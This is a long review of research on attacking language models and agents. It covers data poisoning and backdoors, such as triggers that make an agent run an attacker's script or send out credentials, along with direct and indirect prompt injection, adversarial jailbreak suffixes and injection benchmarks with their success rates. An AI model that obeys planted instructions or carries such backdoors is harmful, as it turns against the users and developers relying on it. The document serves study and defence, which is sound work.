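| Documents in the corpus | 0.1% of the corpus | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 documents | 0.025% |
| 100 million | 100,000 documents | 0.00025% |
| 1 billion | 1 million documents | 0.000025% |

In a corpus of a billion documents, an attacker who needs 0.1% has to plant a million documents, 4,000 times as many as one who needs 250. A larger corpus also tends to draw on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to plant them.

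The pattern held in two further tests. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training a half-trained model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned a finished model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

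However, the pretraining experiments planted only simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether these would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted switch to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the 250-document result does not prove that an attacker could plant a behaviour as complex as data theft in a frontier model.

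### Planting a harmful action

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining text of three models, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that runs commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script whenever a file path in the user's request contained a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need access to the machines to trigger the backdoor.

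When 0.1% of the corpus (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. On a single try, the rate was 50.9%. The 32-try rate was 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, it fell to 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

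The attack failed completely with 250 documents in all five settings that Hu and colleagues tried. That number was enough for gibberish but not for this action, at least in models of this size. It is unclear whether any fixed number would work across sizes. The table shows the results with 50,000 documents and the rare string, where a request again counts as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command.

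| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Success after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the training data explains these results. Each result comes from a single training run, and chance affects the outcome greatly. In three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poisoned data and the company-name trigger, the attack's success rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

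How the documents were written also made a large difference. The 92.7% came from ordinary prose that stated the link between trigger and command, while sample conversations that demonstrated the link achieved 3.2% at the same poisoned share. A threat model that gives only a number of documents therefore leaves out the attacker's skill in writing them.

Researchers also disagree about how well planted behaviour survives clean training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its competitor, without using a trigger. In their smallest model, poisoning raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after clean fine-tuning. In their largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the preference by 19.0 points, of which 2.6 remained. Larger models retained less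 of the planted preference, whereas Hu and colleagues found larger models easier to compromise.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Such training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. These studies differ in the behaviour, the trigger and the clean data, so we can't tell which of these determines whether poison survives. All of them used models far smaller than today's leading ones.

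### Clean data in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning experiments are cheaper, so researchers have run more of them. They mostly support counting examples, but the number needed depends on the goal:

- In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, were enough to bias answers on one kind of task 38.8% of the time, averaged over 12 models.
- *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 100 poisoned examples to make models reveal their private training data. The rate of near-verbatim copying stayed between about 6% and 7.5% as the training set grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.
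- Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents to send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reached a chosen year. In 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data.

Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, so their runs are weak evidence about much larger training sets. Their attacker is also the model's publisher, who can easily write 750 examples, while a contractor who supplies a few dozen could not.

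Adding clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. Another copy, trained on those lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

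Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model cannot learn from the poisoned examples alone whether German goes with the task or the name, because every example contains both. It can learn from the ordinary lists that the task alone does not call for German. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Adding clean data had a similar but weaker effect on harmful behaviour. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, it raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

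The share still matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse for everyone. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured the damage Δ as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. For a poisoned share ε they found

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ. Diluting the poison with clean text does protect against this attacker, who has no trigger for the model to learn.

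### From a web page to the corpus

Souly and colleagues placed their 250 documents directly in the training data. An outsider has to get them past the developer's crawler and filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of one openly documented training pipeline. The chance of success for a page picked at random is therefore

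p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

If each page an attacker tries has probability p of ending up in the corpus, getting n documents in takes about n/p pages. For 250 documents that is roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider it feasible with automated commenting. By the same formula, the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take nearly 400 million pages.

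The attacker's true odds may be worse. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, and their estimate leaves out protections against automated comments when those protections aren't visible in a page's code. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack, for which 250 documents are known to suffice, but kept about two-thirds of the planted false or biased claims.

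The old assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data no longer holds for the kinds of backdoor Souly and colleagues tested, so a larger corpus can't be relied on to dilute them. The objection that attackers may lack access to the data still stands. A manufacturer with 2,500 private photographs is no more exposed than before, because 250 photographs would be 10% of the set and an outsider still has no way to add them. The maker is exposed, however, through any model it downloads and adapts, if that model's developer trained it on the open web. An attacker who plants text in an agent's memory or document store does not need access to training data at all.

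## 2022 and 2023: from the hostile user to hostile content

The first people to attack chatbots did so by typing into the product, and they did not need access to training data either. In researchers' 2022 threat model, the user was the attacker, and the victim was either the developer, whose instructions the user overrode, or the public, whom the model might help the user harm.

### Users against developers

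Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, tested direct prompt injection on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of examples, each setting up a small application such as a grammar checker. Acting as the user, they typed text that told the model to drop its task. In goal hijacking, they tried to make the model print a phrase of the attacker's choice, which worked up to 58.6% of the time with a hostile phrase and up to 70% with a harmless one. In prompt leaking, they tried to make it reveal the developer's instructions, which worked up to 23.6% of the time.

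This attacker, whom Perez and Ribeiro called "low-aptitude" but ill-intentioned, needed no knowledge of the model and no special tools. Persistence helped, because changing a few words of the request raised the rate of prompt leaking from 2.9% to 23.6%. The newest of the five GPT-3 versions tested was the easiest to hijack, with a success rate of 58.6%, compared with 13.8% to 30.5% for the others. That could mean models become easier to hijack as they get better at following instructions, but the rates for the other four did not rise steadily with model size.

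A user who makes a model print a rude phrase on their own screen does little harm. In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) looked for consequences that a business would care about. Their attacker was also a user who could type anything into a commercial application but did not know its instructions, its structure or the model behind it.

In a first test on ten applications, the known attacks had partial success on only two. Many applications treated the user's text as material to process instead of a question to answer. A decision-making assistant, for example, responded to an injected command by listing the command's pros and cons. Others accepted only certain formats, or ran through several steps and timed out.

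Liu and colleagues then built HouYi, a tool that inferred what an application did from its replies, used a language model to write part of each attack, and revised the attempts that failed. It succeeded against 31 of 36 applications, and ten vendors, including the maker of the note-taking product Notion, confirmed the findings. The researchers extracted the instructions of Writesonic, a writing assistant, and used them to build a working imitation. An attacker could also run queries through another application, Parea, at its owner's expense.

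HouYi compromised the 31 applications to different degrees. It set each one up to five tasks, such as writing a sorting program or a spam email, and made five attempts at each task. An application counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded. Only 13 of the 31 leaked what appeared to be their instructions, partly because some had none. The researchers had chosen applications that were easy to sign up for, so the result is not an estimate for the whole market, but it shows that many products on sale in 2023 had little protection against their own customers. The five applications that resisted the attack seem to have done so mostly because of design choices that were not meant as defences. For example, three used specialised models, and one heavily reworked the model's output before showing it.

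### Open weights as a stand-in

In a jailbreak, the same user tries to get past the model's safety training. People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, which took ingenuity, and the prompts often stopped working. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated the search for jailbreaks in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their attacker leaves a harmful request unchanged and adds a suffix that may look like nonsense.

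The search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model would begin its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that starts this way usually goes on to comply. For a set of requests rᵢ and models m, the search looks for the suffix s that minimises

L(s) = −Σᵢ Σₘ log pₘ(tᵢ | rᵢ, s),

where tᵢ is the agreeable opening for request i, and pₘ is the probability that model m gives to that opening. If the probability for one request and one model rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, that term falls from 6.9 to 0.7. The opening has to restate the request because a suffix could otherwise succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Adding up many requests and models favours a suffix that works widely.

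This is a white-box attack, since the attacker uses the weights to estimate which changes to the suffix will help. It resembles the gradient attacks on image classifiers, but does not limit the size of the change. Zou and colleagues point out that their threat model needs no such limit, because no change of wording should make the model produce harmful content.

A suffix developed on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna, an open model, and on 84% of those to Meta's Llama 2. The more important result came from commercial systems, whose weights the researchers did not have. They developed suffixes on Vicuna and another open model, Guanaco, then tried them on the commercial systems with 388 requests.

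| Model | Request alone | With one suffix | With any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

Companies that kept their weights private had in effect assumed that outsiders could only send queries. An attacker could now use an open model to search for adversarial text, then send the result to the closed model. Query limits offer little protection against this, because the attacker needs only a few tries on the closed model.

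How well a transferred attack works depends on how closely the stand-in model resembles the target. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why GPT-3.5 was so vulnerable. The attack's low success rate against Claude 2 could mean that the model was harder to fool, or only that Vicuna and Guanaco were poor substitutes for it. Anthropic's chat website also seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues suggested training open copies of Claude and GPT-4 to test whether closer stand-ins would make the attack more successful.

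They also measured how much a little human effort helps. One researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all the reworded requests succeeded. The team warned the companies before publishing and expected the examples in the paper to stop working.

### The attacker who never talks to the model

By early 2023, chatbots had begun to search the web and read email. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) argued that the attacker therefore did not have to be the user. They coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for such attacks.

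Their attacker has no access to the model but can publish a web page or social media post, send an email, contribute to public code, or trick someone into pasting in text.

Greshake and colleagues built mock applications on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools for searching, reading mail and saving notes. These tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems. The researchers also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. To avoid exposing other people, they put the instructions for Bing Chat in web pages on their own computers. Bing Chat could read these pages through the browser's sidebar.

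| Predicted use | What the planted text achieved | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing information | The chatbot coaxed the user into giving their name, then put it in a link to the attacker's site | Mock application, Bing Chat |
| Fraud | The chatbot told the user they had won a gift card and had to verify their account | Bing Chat |
| Spreading to others | The assistant emailed the planted text to the user's contacts | Mock application |
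| Remote control | The assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server | Mock application |
| Persistence | The assistant saved the instructions and obeyed them again in a later session | Mock application |
| Manipulating answers | The chatbot denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Disruption | The chatbot timed out or returned empty answers | Bing Chat |
| Steering code suggestions | A comment in an imported package changed what the assistant proposed | GitHub Copilot, unreliably |

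Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks but gave no success rates, which they thought would be hard to measure in conversations that change with every reply. They reported that their instructions often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. The Copilot attack was much less effective in larger programs.

The older threat model had shaped Bing Chat's defences. Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the model followed the same kind of text when it arrived on a web page. Microsoft had filtered user input, where it expected an attacker, but not the content of web pages.

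Some of the predictions have since come true, at least in tests. Researchers have used planted text in mail and shared files to extract data from commercial assistants. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) provides a clear experimental case of intrusion. In the experiment, a web page contained instructions for browser agents to grant access to an account or register an address to which a service would send data. Without a defence, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 followed these instructions in all 73 runs, including 53 in which the user had asked them only to read something. The experiment confined the browser to test sites, so it doesn't show that criminals use the attack.

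### Two attackers, two kinds of defence

Not all researchers switched to the new attacker. Liu and colleagues cited Greshake and colleagues' work four months later but explicitly excluded poisoned outside content from their own threat model. Researchers called both attacks prompt injection, but the two differ in almost everything a defender can use.

| | Hostile user | Hostile outsider |
|---|---|---|
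| Writes | The message to the model | A page, email or file that the model reads |
| Chooses the task | Yes | No, and has to wait for a user whose task brings in the text |
| Sees the result | Every reply | Often nothing |
| Usual victim | The developer or the public | The user |
| What the operator can do | Limit queries or close the account | Filter content or restrict what the agent may do |

Refusal training works better against a hostile user than against an outsider targeting an honest user. It teaches a model to recognise requests that are harmful in themselves, such as a request for help with a weapon, but an outsider can often get what they want through an ordinary action. Forwarding an email or approving access is harmless if the account's owner wants it done, so the model has to work out who is asking. Unlike a hostile user's request, though, an honest user's request shows roughly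 what the agent should be doing, so the defender can check the agent's actions against it.

An outsider who can open an account with the same product can also partly make up for the lack of feedback by testing an attack as a user, then planting the version that worked. Later benchmarks, including *AgentSecBench*, adopted Greshake and colleagues' attacker as a standard assumption.

### The hostile user gets a browser

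The hostile user remained a threat, and agents increased what this attacker could do. An agent can send a fraudulent email that a chatbot could only draft. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them when they control a web browser.

The BrowserART test has 100 harmful tasks, each with a matching chat version. Of these, 47 involve producing and spreading harmful content, and 53 involve harmful actions, such as repeatedly guessing a password. Most tasks ran on imitation websites. Without a jailbreak, GPT-4o went along with 12% of the requests in chat and 74% in the browser.

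The researchers then added attacks from chat research, including a fixed suffix from Zou and colleagues' method, and rewrote the requests by hand. The table gives the share of tasks each agent attempted.

| Model behind the agent | Plain request | Adding a fixed suffix | Adding human rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 89% | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | 85% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25% | 35% | 65% |
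| o1-mini | 24% | 35% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 30% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 13% | 20% | 63% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 11% | 14% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 | 10% | 17% | 73% |

GPT-4o is therefore an extreme case. Five of the eight agents attempted less than a quarter of the tasks when asked plainly. But every agent attempted at least 40% when a person reworded the requests, so the attacker's time and skill matter more than the headline comparison suggests.

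Kumar and colleagues looked for what had weakened the refusals. To test whether an agent's long input was the cause, they put a web page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, but only Gemini became noticeably more compliant. Giving the models tools without a browser also made little difference. They suspect that developers had not trained the models to refuse when acting as agents. Some agents also wrote that they could not help and then carried on with the task, so a monitor that looks for apologies would have wrongly counted these cases as refusals.

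BrowserART counts attempts at harm, whether or not the agent succeeds. GPT-4o judged most of the results, with some false positives and false negatives. Neither is likely to explain a gap as large as GPT-4o's, but a difference of a few points between two models may not be meaningful.

### What newer models do

Newer models vary widely in how well they resist attacks, and their refusals still depend on how the user presents the task. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested browser agents against hostile users and outside attackers. Hostile users succeeded 35.3% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 29.2% against GPT-5.4, while outsiders succeeded 62.2% and 42.9% of the time. Against Claude Opus 4.6, hostile users had a low success rate and outsiders had a success rate of 0.0%.

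The attacks had been developed on GPT-5.1, a closed model, and some worked better on Gemini 3 Pro than on any other model tested. Zou and colleagues needed a model with open weights as a stand-in for the target, but an attacker can now use a rival company's closed model. The 0.0% result for Claude Opus 4.6 also comes from attacks tuned to a different model. GPT-5.1 often completed the harmful action before writing a refusal, an odd behaviour also seen in BrowserART.

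These percentages come from different tasks than BrowserART's, so they don't show how far refusals have improved since GPT-4o. The results in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) are less encouraging. GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents never refused a harmful request unless the researchers added a separate safety check and gave the agent refusal as one of its possible actions. With those additions, both agents refused more than 90% of harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a model that doesn't refuse may still be unwilling or unable to comply, so the lack of refusals does not mean that the agents did everything asked of them.

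Results for phones support the same conclusion. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that four open agents never refused a harmful task. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of harassment tasks and 1.4% of fraud tasks, while GPT-5.4 refused 51.3% and 41.7%. Agents refused more often partway through a task, when more of its purpose was visible.

A hostile user can exploit this by hiding their purpose. *AgentHazard* (2026) splits harmful goals into steps that each look legitimate, and the programming agent Claude Code, running on the open model Qwen3-Coder, carried them out 73.63% of the time. *SEAM* (2026) gave agents tasks whose harm was apparent only from the screen, and the agents often went ahead. Adding one sentence describing the hazard to the user's instruction cut the rate of harmful actions by general-purpose open models to between 1.1% and 22.0%.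 These models could recognise the danger when told about it but often failed to infer it themselves. Two models built for operating computers mostly ignored the warning, with rates of 71.6% and 50.7%. Proprietary models did much less harm but also completed less of the harmless work.

The best results against outsiders are far better than in 2023. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that the success rate of injections against its browser agent fell from double digits to about 1% with Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, approved access on a web page's instructions in every undefended run of the consent experiment. The two tests used different attacks as well as different models, so a low rate for a company's strongest model is weak evidence about a product that runs on a cheaper one.

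## 2024 to 2026: benchmarks that fix the attacker

Greshake and colleagues showed that planted text could take over an assistant but gave no success rates. From 2024, researchers built benchmarks to measure these rates. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and attacks with an automatic way of scoring the results. Its builders have to write every assumption about the attacker into code, including where the hostile text appears, how it is worded and what counts as a successful attack. Everyone who later runs the benchmark adopts the same assumptions.

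### One field, one attempt

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. The attacker controls the text of the review but not the reviewer's name or rating. No tools run during the tests. Each test starts as if the agent had already called the right tool and received a reply, which the researchers prepared in advance with GPT-4's help.

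The attacker gets one attempt and never sees the result. The attacker's wording doesn't depend on the user, the model or the request, but they know how the tools work. About 30% of the instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked a detail the tool needed, such as the currency for a sale of bitcoin, and the researchers added it. They reasoned that an agent that stops to ask for a missing detail hasn't resisted the attack. A real outsider would have to get such details right without help.

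An agent built on GPT-4 carried out 23.6% of the attacks. When Zhan and colleagues added a fixed sentence telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, the rate rose to 47.0%. The same sentence lowered Claude 2's rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, perhaps because it made the attack easier to recognise. A version of GPT-4 fine-tuned to call tools carried out only 6.6% of attacks without the sentence and 7.1% with it. The researchers warned that developers could easily filter out a fixed sentence.

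### What the attacker knows in AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office suite, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent chooses its own tools, and each call can change the simulated mailbox or account. A program checks whether an email was sent or money was transferred. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal.

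In AgentDojo, the attacker can write only where an outsider plausibly could, such as in an email or on a web page. But the benchmark stores the correct tool calls for each user task and uses them to place the attack in results that the agent will need to read, so the attack doesn't depend on the agent happening to open the right email.

The standard attack also addresses the model by name and is signed with the user's name. Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much these names helped against GPT-4o.

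| Names in the planted message | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 45.8% |
| Correct user | 46.1% |
| Correct model | 44.8% |
| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, while one wrong name roughly halved the success rate. On these figures, an attacker who guesses the user's name gains 0.3 points if right and loses 22.6 if wrong, so guessing helps only if the guess is right about 99% of the time. Giving the attacker the names is therefore a harmless assumption in this test. The experiment did not test more useful knowledge, such as how a defence works.

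The attacker in AgentDojo can't watch an attempt fail and revise it. As a rough substitute, Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on each case and counted a success if any of them worked. This raised the success rate by about 10 points, though the attacker still learns nothing from each attempt. They wanted others to add attacks aimed at particular defences, and researchers have since run such adaptive attacks on the benchmark.

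Among the 2024 models, attacks succeeded most often against GPT-4o (47.7%), compared with 11.3% for Claude 3 Opus and just under 1% for Command R+. Command R+ also completed only 25.4% of users' tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 69.0% for GPT-4o. A model that often fails at users' tasks will also often fail at the attacker's, so a low attack success rate can reflect limited capability rather than resistance to attack.

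### Leaving the task and finishing the attack

In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) separated these two explanations. They also objected that some earlier tests of web agents gave the attacker too much power. Someone who controls a shop's entire website, for example, can collect card numbers from the checkout page without hijacking anyone's agent.

The attacker in WASP is an ordinary member of a website. They can post issues and comments on a copy of GitLab, where programmers share code, or write posts on a copy of a Reddit-style forum. They can't change the page layout, edit other people's posts or see inside the agent. But in the main tests they know what the user has asked for, and the planted text presents the attacker's task as a necessary step towards it. The attacker's wording is fixed, as in the other two benchmarks.

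WASP measures success in two ways. Intermediate success means the agent has left the user's task, which GPT-4o judges from a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. End-to-end success means the attacker's goal, such as deleting a project, has been achieved, and a program checks for this on the website. The table shows some of the results from 84 tests per agent.

| Agent | Intermediate success | End-to-end success | User's task completed |
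|---|---|---|---|
| o1, abilities described in the system message | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| o1, abilities described in the developer message | 58.3% | 15.5% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 6.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-4o, reading pages as text | 32.1% | 1.2% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, standard set-up | 34.5% | 2.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, web content marked as low priority | 53.6% | 0.0% | 29.8% |

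The choice of measure can change which set-up looks safer. Moving the description of o1's abilities from one message to another cut the number of agents that left their task from 72 to 49, but completed attacks fell only from 14 to 13. For GPT-4o-mini, the two measures moved in opposite directions when web content was marked as low priority, a label the model's training should have taught it to respect. More agents left their task, but none completed an attack. The marking also cut the share of user tasks completed from 75.0% to 29.8%, so this agent may have been worse at everything.

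Evtimov and colleagues call this "security by incompetence" because hijacked agents clicked on the wrong things, got confused or drifted back to the user's task. The end-to-end rate is closer to the harm an attacker could do with the agents of early 2025, while the intermediate rate better indicates the risk from later agents, which will make fewer mistakes while working for the attacker.

The gap between the measures also depends on the length of the attack. In InjecAgent's data-theft cases, the attack needs only two tool calls. GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of cases and went on to send it to the attacker in 31.9%. Most of WASP's goals take several steps on a real web page, and the agent can fail at any of them.

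Later papers do not always distinguish between the measures. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites WASP for attack success rates of 16% to 86% without mentioning that the higher figure counts agents that left their task. *ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on a browser defence, replaces the hijacked agent with scripts that carry out WASP's 12 GitLab attacks directly, so the agent's mistakes don't affect the result. This is a demanding test of a defence that blocks actions, but it can't show how often a model would be hijacked.

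### Gaps in the first designs

All three benchmarks leave out conditions that agents meet in ordinary use:

- **Memory and repeated tasks.** Each test is a single task. AgentDojo doesn't cover a user who gives an agent several tasks in one session, although planted text could tell the agent to wait for a task that comes with the right tools. No test carries memory over to another session.
- **Other agents.** One agent works alone, so an attack can't spread through messages between agents.
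- **Real accounts.** InjecAgent uses prepared replies, AgentDojo simulated applications, and WASP private copies of websites.
- **Ordinary surroundings.** InjecAgent's editable field contains only the attack, whereas a real attacker could hide it in a genuine-looking review.
- **The odds of being read.** The tests arrange for the agent to meet the hostile text, so their success rates don't include the chance that it never does.
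- **Tool descriptions.** The attacker writes to tool results or web pages, but not to tool descriptions. Benchmarks for MCP have since taken up this channel.

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured the effect of the last omission. They gave 13 models AgentDojo's tasks and a tool controlled by the attacker, and put the same hostile text in either the tool's result or its description. Gemini-3-Flash carried out 8.8% of attacks when the text was in the result and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%.

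Moving the text reversed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, or 44.9%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs, so a model's rank on one channel was a poor predictor of its rank on the other. For most models, however, testing only tool results understated the worse of the two scores by little. The median gap was 1.4 points, and the average was 9.1, with much of the average due to Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4.

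### LivePI: real accounts and seven ways in

Three benchmarks from 2026 each changed a different assumption. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) replaced the simulation with a working installation of OpenClaw, an agent that can use a computer's files, programs and online accounts, and connected it to live test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram and to a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. The attacker could be the sender of an email, the author of a file, public tutorial or code package, or a stranger in a group chat who had no permission to message the agent privately.

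The attacks still used fixed wording. The researchers combined seven channels, 12 techniques and five goals, such as switching off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency, and kept the 169 feasible combinations. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and the researchers checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transaction records. The table groups the three chat services together.

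| Channel | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code package | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

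The group-chat attacks always succeeded, at least partly because OpenClaw, the software around the models, gave messages from group members the same label as the user's own instructions. Tool results had a separate label. A test that sent text straight to the model would have missed the shared label.

The totals depend heavily on how many cases the researchers wrote for each channel. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. Weighting the five channels equally would raise the overall attack success rate against the model from 10.7% to 30.4%. The code-package channel has only four cases, too few for a reliable rate.

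Zhao and colleagues also added a filter and a set of rules for approving tool calls, including seven rules written for this installation. Together, the filter and rules cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.3-Codex to 0% and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But the team designed the defence for the benchmark's attacks and cautions against reading the result as general protection.

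### An attacker who rehearses

In *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can run the same or a similar task on a comparable agent, study what it does, and revise the attack before the real run. Once that run starts, the attacker cannot change the attack. The hostile text can be in a tool's description or result, in memory, in an existing or new file, or in a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent loads for a type of work.

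The researchers recorded Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, each doing 320 tasks without interference. A language model analyzed each recording and designed an attack to fit it. The agent then repeated the task with the attack's hostile text in place. If the attack failed, the language model could read a diagnosis and try again, with up to three attempts per design brief for Claude Code and two for Codex.

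In one successful attack, the agent's job was to reconcile refunds. After it issued a legitimate refund, the tool's reply included a note that an earlier refund to another customer had bounced. The agent confirmed that the order, amount and payee matched genuine records and sent that customer a second refund of $3,612.59. It then listed the payment in an otherwise complete report.

The final collection has 479 attacks, all of which passed through at least two linked steps while the agent continued the user's work. Most (87.1%) had three or more steps. In 80.8% of cases the agent delivered the user's work intact, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed the attack.

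Liu, Han and colleagues stress that these numbers are not success rates, because they kept only attacks that worked. But for each of the 640 recorded tasks, the search found at least one attack that the judging model rated successful. Rehearsal was therefore enough to find a way into these two products on a wide range of work, though the search does not measure how often a single planned attack would succeed.

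The benchmark scores auditors, which are programs that decide whether to allow an agent's next consequential action. It contains 3,112 such actions, and an auditor should block 1,140 of them. The team's auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 5, caught 86% of these and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the actions it should have allowed. The best of the rival auditors on that model caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%. AgentDojo's final check can show that money moved, but not which earlier action a defence should have stopped.

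### Tampering without a command

In most earlier benchmarks, the attacker tries to make the agent do a separate task of the attacker's choosing. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), the attacker instead tries to change the outcome of the task the agent is already doing. This attacker is a legitimate participant, such as a buyer in a dispute, who can write only where they normally would and doesn't know exactly what the user will ask.

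In one of the 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a damaged-item claim and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer wants $1,074.99. The researchers wrote up to three versions of each of six kinds of false statement, all meant to produce the same outcome. Including attacks that combined several kinds, there were 1,433 in total. The table shows average success against five models, with and without a defence that detects and removes suspicious text.

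| What the planted text misstates | Example | No defence | With detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Issue a refund of $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule | Policy adds repair costs to refunds | 21.2% | 5.4% |
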